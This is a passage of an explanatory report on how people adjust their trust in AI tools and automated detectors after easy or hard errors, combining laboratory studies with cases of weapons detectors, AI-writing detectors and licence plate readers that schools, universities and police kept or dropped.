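Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a mistake. Most users know little about how an AI works or what its developers trained it on, so they may reasonably start by expecting it to perform as a person would. They could instead learn about each kind of task separately. This avoids false generalisations but takes many more observations, so they might go without a useful AI for a long time.

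Distrust is justified when an easy failure reveals a fault that also affects hard cases. Suppose someone working alone gets 50 of 100 hard mathematics questions right. An AI that works properly would get 80 right, but one that misreads minus signs would get only 30. There is a 10% chance that the AI has this fault. It fails an easy question 30% of the time if it has the fault and 1% of the time if it doesn't. One easy failure then raises the chance of the fault from 10% to 77% and lowers the AI's expected score on the hard questions from 75 to about 42. That is below the person's own score of 50, so they should stop using the AI, at least until someone has checked it.

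If the failure instead came from a quirk that affects only easy questions, as with one of the aids Madhavan and colleagues tested, the AI's expected score on hard questions is still 75. People who stopped using it for hard questions would get 25 fewer right in every 100.

What someone should infer also depends on which AI they are using. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same mathematics questions to two other models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Their fitted lines, also now out of date, put GPT-4's accuracy on the easiest questions at about 98% and Bard's at about 74%. Bard's accuracy also fell by about 0.3 percentage points for every further point of human difficulty, almost exactly the decline that people had wrongly expected of ChatGPT.

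If someone were given one of these two models with even odds and didn't know which, the fitted lines imply that the chance it was GPT-4 would be about 7% after a failure on one of the easiest questions and about 17% after a failure on a question that 80% of people get wrong. That person would be right to react more strongly to the easy failure. If the choice were between ChatGPT and Bard instead, the chance that it was ChatGPT would be roughly one in three after either failure, so the easy one would deserve little or no extra weight.

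When an operator doesn't know how good a detector is, an error on an easy case is strong evidence of a bad detector if bad detectors of that type usually fail on easy cases and good ones hardly ever do, but weak evidence if both make occasional absurd mistakes. The operator can find out how good the detector is by testing it on hard cases with known answers, since help is most valuable on hard cases.

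People can make the same mistake about one another. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of someone who makes basic grammatical errors in a foreign language, which may lead listeners to underestimate the speaker's intelligence or education. The same errors would be stronger evidence about either trait if the speaker were native.

### Too much trust after an impressive success

The reasoning that makes people judge an AI too harshly after it fails an easy task also makes them judge it too generously after it solves a hard one. In the worked example, solving a hard task raises the chance that an agent is strong to 67%, compared with 55% for an easy task. If a task's difficulty for humans is irrelevant to the AI, solving the hard task is no stronger evidence of ability. In the experiment with ChatGPT, difficulty affected people's reactions to successes about twice as strongly as their reactions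 to failures, so projection may be at least as likely to cause overuse as disuse.

Dreyfuss and Raux extended their model to an AI that improves over time. In the model, people who assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI at first wait too long to use it, even on tasks where it already outperforms them. Once its overall record convinces them, they use it for everything, including tasks where people are still better. Both mistakes come from believing that an AI must be either better than people at everything or worse at everything.

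In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raphaël Raux suggested that when developers use human raters to help train an AI, they could give extra weight to avoiding the errors that most damage users' trust, rather than only maximising the quality of its answers. That could keep people from abandoning a good system because of a few absurd mistakes. But if developers removed only the absurd mistakes from an unreliable system, its users would lose the clearest warning to check its other answers.

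## A 2026 experiment that found no extra penalty for easy errors

Dreyfuss and Raux found that people lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after an easy failure than after a hard one. If people act on such judgements, an AI tool that fails on simple tasks should lose more users than one that fails equally often on complex tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* tested this prediction on 577 US adults, who could bid for the chance to use an AI tool that draws diagrams. Participants bid less after seeing more errors, but errors on the simplest diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on harder ones. This surprised the researchers, Jacy Reese Anthis, Hannah Cha and colleagues, who had based their prediction partly on earlier studies of how people react to algorithms' mistakes.

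### Earlier evidence on algorithms that err

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms a human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced it partly to seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants received application data on business students and had to forecast how well each student had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw the model's results on 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for forecasting ten more students would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

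People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, in most of the studies even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, whereas seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

The model forecast better than the participants did, but still not very accurately. Judging by the bonuses in the first study, its forecasts fell within five percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time, compared with 14% for participants. People who had expected an accurate model had good reason to think less of it, but not to prefer their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues did not vary whether the model erred on easy or hard cases.

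Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, did vary this. Their participants read 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a laptop or a jacket, each labelled as one or the other, and said whether each label was correct. The researchers chose ten easy sentences, ten difficult ones and ten that were impossible to classify, based on how often other people had identified the product. Everyone in the three groups of 45 saw eight wrong labels, so 73% of the labels were always correct. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of labels.

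| Where the eight wrong labels were | Labels participants rejected | Labels they later estimated were wrong | Accuracy they estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | about 11 | about 10 | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | about 6 | about 8 | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | about 4 | about 7 | 78% |

Participants thought the labels were least accurate when the errors were on easy sentences. But they also noticed more of those errors, and they tended to accept a label when in doubt. The first two groups differed by more than four in the number of labels they rejected, but by only about two in the number they later estimated were wrong. The difference in how many errors participants noticed is therefore enough to explain the result. Those two groups' ratings of performance on a seven-point scale did not differ significantly.

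Two further groups saw only correct labels. They estimated accuracy at 95% when all the sentences were easy, but at only 82% when the set included difficult and impossible ones. People can therefore rate a classifier as less accurate because of hard cases, even when it labels them correctly. Papenmeier and colleagues did not tell participants that a machine had chosen the labels, or which sentences were easy, so the results may not show how people judge an AI.

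### Bidding for the chance to use a tool

In the diagram experiment, participants first watched the AI tool attempt ten diagrams. For each, they saw a sketch and a written prompt and guessed whether the tool would succeed, earning $0.10 for each correct guess. The simplest diagram had three elements in a line, and the most complex had seven with a complication such as a fork. The tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, either easiest or hardest first, and then saw a summary of the results.

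Participants then considered eight more diagrams of varying difficulty and, for each one, stated the most they would pay to use the tool with a prompt of their own. The computer drew a random price. Participants who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and received $0.50 if the tool produced the right diagram.

This procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, rewards people for bidding what they think the chance is worth. The bid determines whether they buy, but not how much they pay. Suppose someone thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, which makes an attempt worth 0.6 × $0.50, or $0.30. If they bid only $0.20, they miss the chance to buy at $0.25. If they bid $0.40, they might have to pay $0.35, which is more than the attempt is worth to them. For someone who doesn't mind risk,

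best bid = believed chance of success × $0.50.

Bids have consequences, unlike trust ratings, and can show a partial loss of confidence, which an all-or-nothing choice cannot. But bids also reflect people's dislike of gambling, the effort of writing a prompt and their doubts about their own prompts.

### More errors lowered bids, but easy errors did not clearly lower them further

| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Mean bid | Chance of success implied by the bid | Success rate seen |
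|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | 90% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | 70% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | 50% |

Bids fell only slightly as errors increased. From the top row to the bottom, the success rate that participants saw fell by 40 percentage points, while the chance of success implied by their bids fell by only 12. Even when the tool had made only one error, people bid much less than the $0.45 its record justified.

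The mean bid was $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones. The unrounded means differed by about one cent, which was not significant (*p* = 0.16). The difference did not grow when participants saw several errors instead of one.

Participants' stated views of AI did change slightly. Before and after the tasks, they rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". These ratings changed less favorably after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones, by 0.09 points (*p* = 0.036). The evidence is weak, because a test for a difference in either direction, rather than only the predicted one, would have given a *p* of about 0.07. The statements were also about AI in general, not this tool.

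Anthis and colleagues found a larger difference among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five errors, these people bid roughly ten cents less when the errors had been on simple diagrams. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already knew it can fail at simple things.

This comparison was exploratory. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but the margins of error look too small. The margins are about as narrow as those for the whole sample, although each of the six conditions had only about 96 people, divided into three subgroups. That could happen if the analysis treated each person's eight bids as coming from eight different people.

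### How large a penalty the experiment could have missed

Anthis and colleagues chose a sample large enough to give them a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five cents. The results rule out a penalty that large, but not a penalty of up to three or four cents. Two extra errors lowered the average bid by only two or three cents, so an error's difficulty could still matter about as much as two extra errors. The results are also compatible with the drop of about five percentage points that Dreyfuss and Raux found, which would lower a bid by only 2.5 cents when the reward is 50 cents.

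Another of the experiment's tests provides little evidence of a penalty for easy errors, although it seems to favour one. The researchers tested whether easy errors reduced bids at least as much as two additional hard errors, with a margin of $0.05. Three easy errors passed this test against five hard ones, while one easy error narrowly failed it against three hard ones. But the margin was larger than the usual effect of two errors, so a tool could pass even if people treated easy and hard errors exactly alike.

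The difference in difficulty may also have been too small for participants to find errors on simple cases more foolish than errors on complex ones. In the groups that saw five errors, a line of five elements counted as simple and a five-element diagram with a fork counted as complex.

The bids were also averages over diagrams of mixed difficulty. Someone who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid little for those and more for complex ones. Someone who saw the opposite pattern should have done the reverse, and both could have the same average. Bids for the complex diagrams alone would be a more direct test of whether distrust spreads from easy cases to difficult ones, as Madhavan and colleagues found.

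Participants had no experience with the tool either. They watched it respond to someone else's prompts and did not see the results of their own prompts until the end. None of them had relied on a diagram and then discovered it was wrong. The experiment therefore concerns people deciding whether to try a tool. Experienced operators may react differently when a detector they use every day misses something obvious.

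### Whether visibility explains the difference

Participants in the diagram experiment could see every error, whether the diagram was simple or complex. If easy errors usually do more harm because people are more likely to notice them, the experiment removed most of that difference.

Four experiments support this explanation. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, define a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. They found that people were less willing to use a predictive model or a language model after blatant mistakes than after mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. People avoided another person after a blatant mistake in much the same way, which counts against the idea that they judge machines more harshly. The conference abstract gives no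 effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the penalty was larger than the few cents that the diagram experiment could have missed.

Visibility may not be the whole explanation. In *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023), 657 people forecast the prices of either stocks or cryptocurrencies with help from an automated system, and learned the true price after every round. The system was nearly perfect for five rounds and then missed by almost 20%. Afterwards, average trust was 63.2 out of 100 for stocks, the easier task, and 66.6 for cryptocurrencies.

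Candrian and Scherer suggest that people blame a failure on the task when the task is hard, and on the system when it is easy. They told participants that cryptocurrency prices were much less stable, which gave people a ready excuse for the error. The difference was small and was in stated trust, not use. Calling the system "AI" instead of "algorithmic" made a slightly larger difference: average trust was 67.1 for "AI" and 62.7 for "algorithmic".

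### Failures that people can predict

AI systems can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard, a pattern AI researchers call the "jagged frontier". Anthis and colleagues expected this unevenness to put people off by making a tool seem unpredictable. To explain why it apparently didn't, they distinguish alignment, meaning how well a tool's strengths and weaknesses match what the user expected, from clarity, meaning how sure the user is about what the tool can do.

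A tool's strengths can be clear to users without resembling a person's. People know that a calculator does arithmetic far better than anyone and cannot hold a conversation, and they use it without hesitation. Alignment makes learning quicker, because users who already expect the right pattern need fewer examples to confirm it. In the diagram experiment, a tool that failed on simple diagrams did not match expectations, but its failures followed a pattern that was easy to see.

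A tool is more useful when its failures are predictable, whether or not they resemble human failures. Suppose each attempt costs $0.30 and a success earns $0.50. A tool that fails on a random half of diagrams earns an average of $0.25 per attempt, which is less than it costs, so it isn't worth using. If the tool instead fails on every simple diagram and succeeds on every complex one, a user who knows this can pay for it only on complex diagrams and gain $0.20 each time. A tool with the reverse pattern would be just as profitable for a user who needs help with both kinds.

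This explanation came after the results, and the experiment did not test it. All the error patterns were easy to learn, so there was no unpredictable tool for comparison. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which some errors occur at random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label. They expect that errors without a clear pattern would reduce use more than errors with an unexpected but obvious one.

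Telling people which cases an algorithm handles better may not change how much they trust it. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) had 24 people watch simulated algorithms identify the letters S and H. Some of the algorithms were better at one letter than the other, and the researchers told half the participants which letter that was. This had no effect on how much participants said they trusted the algorithms. But the groups were tiny, and participants made no decisions that the information could have helped with.

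Operators of real detectors would usually find it harder to learn a pattern than the participants in the diagram experiment did. Those participants saw ten attempts in order of difficulty, but an operator watching for a rare event may wait years to see ten true cases.

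## Schools, universities and police that dropped AI detectors

A programmer whose time is wasted by a bug finder's false reports can usually stop using the tool. When a school, university or police department uses a detector on people, a false alarm often does the most harm to the person flagged, who has no say in whether the organisation keeps the detector. The organisation may therefore tolerate many false alarms. It may also give up a detector whose alarms are mostly true, because the few false ones do too much harm.

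False alarms were the main reason a Pennsylvania high school stopped using a weapons detector, and one of several reasons Vanderbilt University disabled an AI-writing detector. False alarms probably had little to do with the Los Angeles police letting a contract for licence plate readers lapse, although some journalists blamed them. Baltimore County kept its gun detector even after a false alarm led police to handcuff students at gunpoint.

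### A Wi-Fi weapons detector in Pennsylvania

Hempfield Area High School, in western Pennsylvania, agreed to try Wi-AI, a weapons detector made by CurvePoint, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Sensors near the entrances send out Wi-Fi signals and measure how people and their belongings disturb the signals. Software compares the disturbance with patterns typical of a weapon and can alert staff by text or email.

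In StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons*, CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said the company had committed to 95% accuracy for its first schools and put the false alarm rate at under 4%. Schools would agree acceptance criteria in a contract and could withdraw if the detector didn't meet them.

CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* reports that installation at the district's high school began in December 2025 and that the school was due to start using the system in late September 2026. But the detector kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs as weapons, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a local television station that its accuracy was "not near 95%". The school turned it off, and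 the district put full use on hold.

Even at the promised 4% false alarm rate, a school of 1,500 students would have had about 60 false alarms every morning. If one student brought a gun on one day of a 180-day school year, staff would deal with about 10,800 false alarms and one true alarm. If the 95% target meant the share of all students judged correctly, a detector that never sounded would have easily exceeded it, because almost no students bring guns.

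The false alarms probably did little harm to Hempfield's students, because the school already had a walk-through detector called OpenGate and never came to depend on the new one. It is less clear whether the mistakes count as errors on easy cases, since a person can easily tell a water bottle from a gun, but only after opening the bag. The errors may have been so damaging simply because students carry such things every day.

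Here false alarms seem to have caused the decision, although the company might not have supported full use anyway. Smith told TechSpot that Hempfield had been a test site, that "environmental challenges" had made the system less reliable, and that CurvePoint was not currently supporting operational use anywhere. The decision to stop was not disuse, because the district had a standard before it began, the detector failed to meet it, and the school kept a detector it already used.

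The district remained willing to use weapons detectors after this experience. In September 2026, its board approved five more OpenGate systems for elementary schools, at a cost of about $121,000, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District to install weapon detection systems in elementary schools*. Holtzman also said the district was open to testing CurvePoint's technology again.

### When every alarm holds up a queue

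Pinellas County in Florida gave up sooner, ending a trial of walk-through weapons detectors at two high schools after 10 days. The trial began in April 2026 and was planned to last until the end of May. Laptops, scissors and metal water bottles set the detectors off, and students waited in long lines outside, according to FOX 13's *Pinellas County high schools halt weapon detector pilot program after long lines*. Students said staff sometimes turned the detectors off to keep the lines moving. One parent said some students had stopped bringing their school computers because getting them through was a hassle.

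A false alarm at a school entrance holds up the student and everyone behind them, so delays grow quickly at busy times. The superintendent said the trial was ended to avoid disrupting exams, but Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system* attributes the decision to complaints about lines and false alarms. The district concluded that it had needed more trained staff and different sensitivity settings, so a better-run trial might have lasted longer. The district was still considering two units for occasional use.

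Baltimore's city schools, by contrast, have kept scanners that raise far more alarms than most people in the laboratory experiments faced. The scanners, made by Evolv, check about 14,000 students entering 27 high schools each morning, and about 30% of entries trigger an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a morning, or roughly 750,000 in a school year. Nearly all are for things like laptops and drink containers. The schools found no weapons in the 2024–25 school year, and had found one BB gun in the following school year when city officials discussed the system in January 2026.

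A school official told the city council that the scanners seemed to deter students from bringing weapons. They may, but finding no weapons could also mean that few students were bringing them in the first place. Staff could search just as many bags by picking three students in ten at random, which might deter students equally well. Without comparing the two methods, it is hard to say whether keeping the scanners is sensible or a misuse of them.

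Schools can also reduce the disruption from false alarms by changing what students do. Many districts report repeated false alarms from spiral notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles, according to Education Week (2026), and some, including Charlotte-Mecklenburg in North Carolina, tell students to hold the items that often set off the detectors. This speeds up the line but makes students do part of the detector's work.

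Misses can also lead operators to stop using a detector. The school district in Utica, New York, spent $3.7 million on an Evolv weapons detection system and shelved it after it failed to detect a knife that was later used in a stabbing at school, Louisville Public Media (2023) reported. People in the laboratory often overlooked misses, but the stabbing made this one obvious. A gun worn on the hip should be about as easy to detect as any weapon, but the acting superintendent said the system had also twice missed one on a state trooper.

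### Armed police and a bag of crisps

Baltimore County's school district, which is separate from the city's, uses Omnilert's detector to search video from thousands of school cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the detector flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

Two groups of people checked the alert before anyone called the police. Omnilert's reviewers thought the image looked like a gun and passed it on to the district. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7.04 p.m., and the district's safety staff and a police sergeant had cancelled it by 7.06. At 7.17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7.23.

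The principal received the alert as a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone, which can hide the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking with police, who had by then cleared the school grounds, The Baltimore Banner reported. Officers had already pointed guns at the students, handcuffed them and found a bag of crisps when they searched them.

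Accounts differ on whether the error was obvious. An Omnilert spokesperson said the image looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it wasn't one. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips, according to Griffin (2025). The students' lawsuit alleges that the three people who cancelled the alert recognised the bag, and that the detector's confidence rating was 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The state's inspector general for education concluded that the position of Allen's hand, not the bag, had set off the alert. The public has not been able to judge because Omnilert would not release the image.

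The mistake at Kenwood was the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police, according to the inspector general's report as described by The Baltimore Banner. Yet armed officers responded to an alert that had already been cancelled. According to Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, a lawyer for the students says all the officers had photographs of one of the boys holding a bag of chips. If so, they could have checked the alert against the photographs but acted on it first.

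Some of the officers distrusted the detector. One told the students that "AI is not the best", and another swore about Omnilert, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. But their opinion of the detector had little effect on whether they responded, because they had received a report of a person with a weapon, which police can hardly ignore. Some nurses similarly answer a monitor they think little of.

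The New Republic also states that 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. The inspector general's finding, as the Banner reports it, is weaker, because an alert can correctly identify something that needs attention but not a police response, such as a realistic toy gun that staff deal with by calling the student's parents.

The district kept the detector. A few days after the incident, the superintendent said it had worked as intended by alerting people who would then look at the image (CBS News, *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). The district retrained its staff and reminded them of the procedure. Its three-year, $2.6 million contract runs until 2027. In November 2026, when four students sued, the district told TMZ that it still used Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). Omnilert apologised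 to the students and said a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled.

The district's decision to keep the detector is easy to understand. When the procedure works, a false alarm takes up two minutes of a few employees' time. When it fails, as it did here, the students suffer nearly all the harm, though the district may later face lawsuits. The benefits are harder to establish. A county councilman said officials had shown him cases in which the detector helped prevent bad outcomes, but the public statement gives no details. According to StateScoop, Omnilert's detector also missed the gun used in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 because of where the cameras were.

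Even the students' lawsuit asks the court to stop the district from using the detector only until the district improves its training and procedures, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. One possible improvement is to send alerts to fewer people. At Kenwood, 15 people received the alert, 10 of them from the police department. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same detector but sends alerts only to its security team, whose director told Griffin that principals are not security experts. Sending alerts to fewer people would leave fewer who could act on a false alarm by mistake, though it would not reduce the number of false alarms.

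In December 2025 a similar detector, made by ZeroEyes, flagged a clarinet that a student in a military costume was holding like a rifle at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. ZeroEyes' reviewers passed the alert on, and the school went into lockdown while police looked for a gunman. The mistake was obvious once someone found the clarinet, but evidently not from the picture. Neither the company nor the principal treated the false alarm as a reason to give up the detector. The company defended the alert as better safe than sorry, and the principal asked parents to warn their children against pretending to have a weapon.

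### AI-writing detectors at universities

A school can check an alarm by opening a bag or looking at a picture again, but a university usually has no comparable way to check whether an AI-writing detector is right. Turnitin, whose software universities use to find plagiarism, added such a detector in April 2023. Its plagiarism reports show the matching source, which a teacher can read, while its AI-writing reports give a percentage and mark the suspect passages, with no original to compare them with. Drafts or a conversation with the student may help, but an honest student may not have kept drafts, and a dishonest one may be able to explain the essay well.

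Vanderbilt University, in Tennessee, disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023 after several months of testing. It explained that Turnitin claimed a 1% false alarm rate and that the university had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022. At that rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. This estimate treats all the papers as human work, which is reasonable because nearly all of them predated ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

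Most operators judge a detector by the alarms they have responded to, but Vanderbilt used the advertised false alarm rate to work out how many students false alarms would affect. It did not need to identify any wrongly flagged papers, and in most cases it could not have. Failures on easy cases therefore cannot explain its decision to drop the detector, because nobody can tell at a glance that an essay was wrongly flagged.

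Most flags could still be correct under this estimate, because AI-written essays are far more common than guns in school bags. Suppose students had used AI to write 10% of the 75,000 papers, and the detector caught 85% of those. It would flag 6,375 papers correctly and 675 wrongly, so about 90% of its flags would be correct. People in the chemical plant experiments obeyed nearly all alarms when about that share were true.

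Whether a university should do the same depends on how bad it is to punish an honest student. Under the rule used for the chemical plant, treating every flag as proof is worthwhile only if a wrongful punishment is less than about nine times as bad as letting a cheat go unpunished. According to an old legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A university that took the maxim literally could not treat flags as proof, even though nine in ten were right. It could still use them as a reason to talk to the student, if it could rely on its teachers to do no more than that.

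Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin had not explained in detail how the detector worked, and Vanderbilt was concerned about privacy and about evidence that AI-writing detectors are more likely to flag people writing in a second language. The lack of explanation and the uneven flagging are both connected with the false alarms. A teacher who doesn't know why the software flagged an essay cannot judge whether the flag is wrong, and errors that fall mostly on one group of students are more unfair than the same number spread evenly.

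Other universities have since stopped using Turnitin's detector: Australian Catholic University in March 2025, the University of Waterloo in Canada in September 2025, and Curtin University in Australia at the start of 2026. Many others still use AI-writing detectors. Turnitin advises against treating a score as the sole basis for action against a student. This advice limits the harm from a false alarm, but it leaves teachers to find other evidence, which the detector cannot provide.

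### Stolen-car alerts in Los Angeles

Licence plate readers photograph passing cars and check their plates against "hot lists", which include cars reported stolen. In July 2026, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) let its agreement with one supplier, Flock Safety, expire just after an audit found that many cars flagged as stolen were not. Straight Arrow News linked the two events in *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* and reported an error rate of 32.3% for Flock's cameras.

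No such rate appears in the audit itself, the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). The audit covers August and September 2025 and reports these results for alerts shown to officers in their cars.

| What the audit counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Different licence plates that raised alerts | 5,911 |
| Match confirmed, no action recorded | 4,575 |
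| Match confirmed, but the action recorded was inaccurate | 1,182 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Match confirmed, but the vehicle was not stolen | 161 |
| Stops that led to arrests | 68 |

Officers recovered 337 stolen cars and found that another 161 cars were not stolen, so the 32.3% is 161 divided by 498. It leaves out the 4,575 alerts with no recorded action, and nobody knows how many of those cars were stolen. Dividing 161 by all 5,911 plates would count every car nobody investigated as a correct alert and give a rate below 3%. The categories also add up to more than 5,911, so some must overlap, and the Office of the Inspector General warns that the data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

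Neither percentage measures how well Flock's cameras read plates. The results came from cameras inside police cars, supplied by another company, Axon, whereas Flock's were mounted on poles. In all 161 cases, the camera had read the plate correctly. The audit gives the example of a recovered car that stays on a hot list because nobody has updated the record. Such an alert is a nuisance alarm, which even a perfect camera would raise, because it is correct by the plate reader's own rule.

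Officers must try to verify an alert before they stop a car, but if they look up the plate in an out-of-date database, the result will confirm a false alert. Unlike the checks in the chemical plant experiments, this one can repeat the alarm's error.

That mistake may have serious consequences for the driver. Officers often make what the police call a high-risk stop, in which they call for backup and a helicopter, draw their guns and order the driver out of the car. They used these tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests. The audit does not report how many of the 161 drivers faced a high-risk stop. It states only that "subsequent investigations" showed the cars were not stolen, although CBS News' *LAPD pauses use of Flock license plate reading cameras* describes all 161 cases as traffic stops.

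Among the alerts with a known result, officers recovered about two stolen cars for every alert on a car that was not stolen. If that ratio held for every alert, acting on one would be worthwhile only if a wrongful stop were less than about twice as bad as leaving a stolen car on the road. Many people would say that pointing guns at an innocent driver is worse than that. This is a reason to make the first response gentler rather than to ignore the alerts, since ignoring them would also lose the recoveries.

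The software records "no action taken" whenever an officer selects nothing. The officer may have already learned to ignore the alerts, or may be dealing with an emergency or unable to turn round safely. The high number of alerts with no recorded action therefore does not show how many were ignored out of distrust.

False alarms probably did little to end the Flock agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD suspends use of Flock surveillance cameras over privacy issues* (2026) reports that the agreement was due to expire anyway, and that the department's chief information officer said the unresolved issue was who owned the data and what happened to it. Critics feared that the data would reach federal immigration authorities, and several other cities had already left Flock over similar concerns. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that the wrong alerts were part of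 the reason, and the audit may have added to the pressure. But the alerts in the audit came from Axon's cameras, so a department that had lost faith in them would have had more reason to drop Axon than Flock, and the LAPD kept using Axon's readers.

The Los Angeles police chief still called licence plate readers "a very valuable investigative tool", according to KESQ's *LA police commission OKs suspension of Flock cameras amid contract talks* (2026). The city's police commission suspended the installation of new cameras until the public had been consulted, and told the department to keep proper records of stops that begin with an alert. Barajas (2026) reported in *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?* that by 23 July the department was negotiating a new contract with Flock. A recovered car will keep triggering alerts until someone takes it off the list, whichever company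 supplies the cameras.
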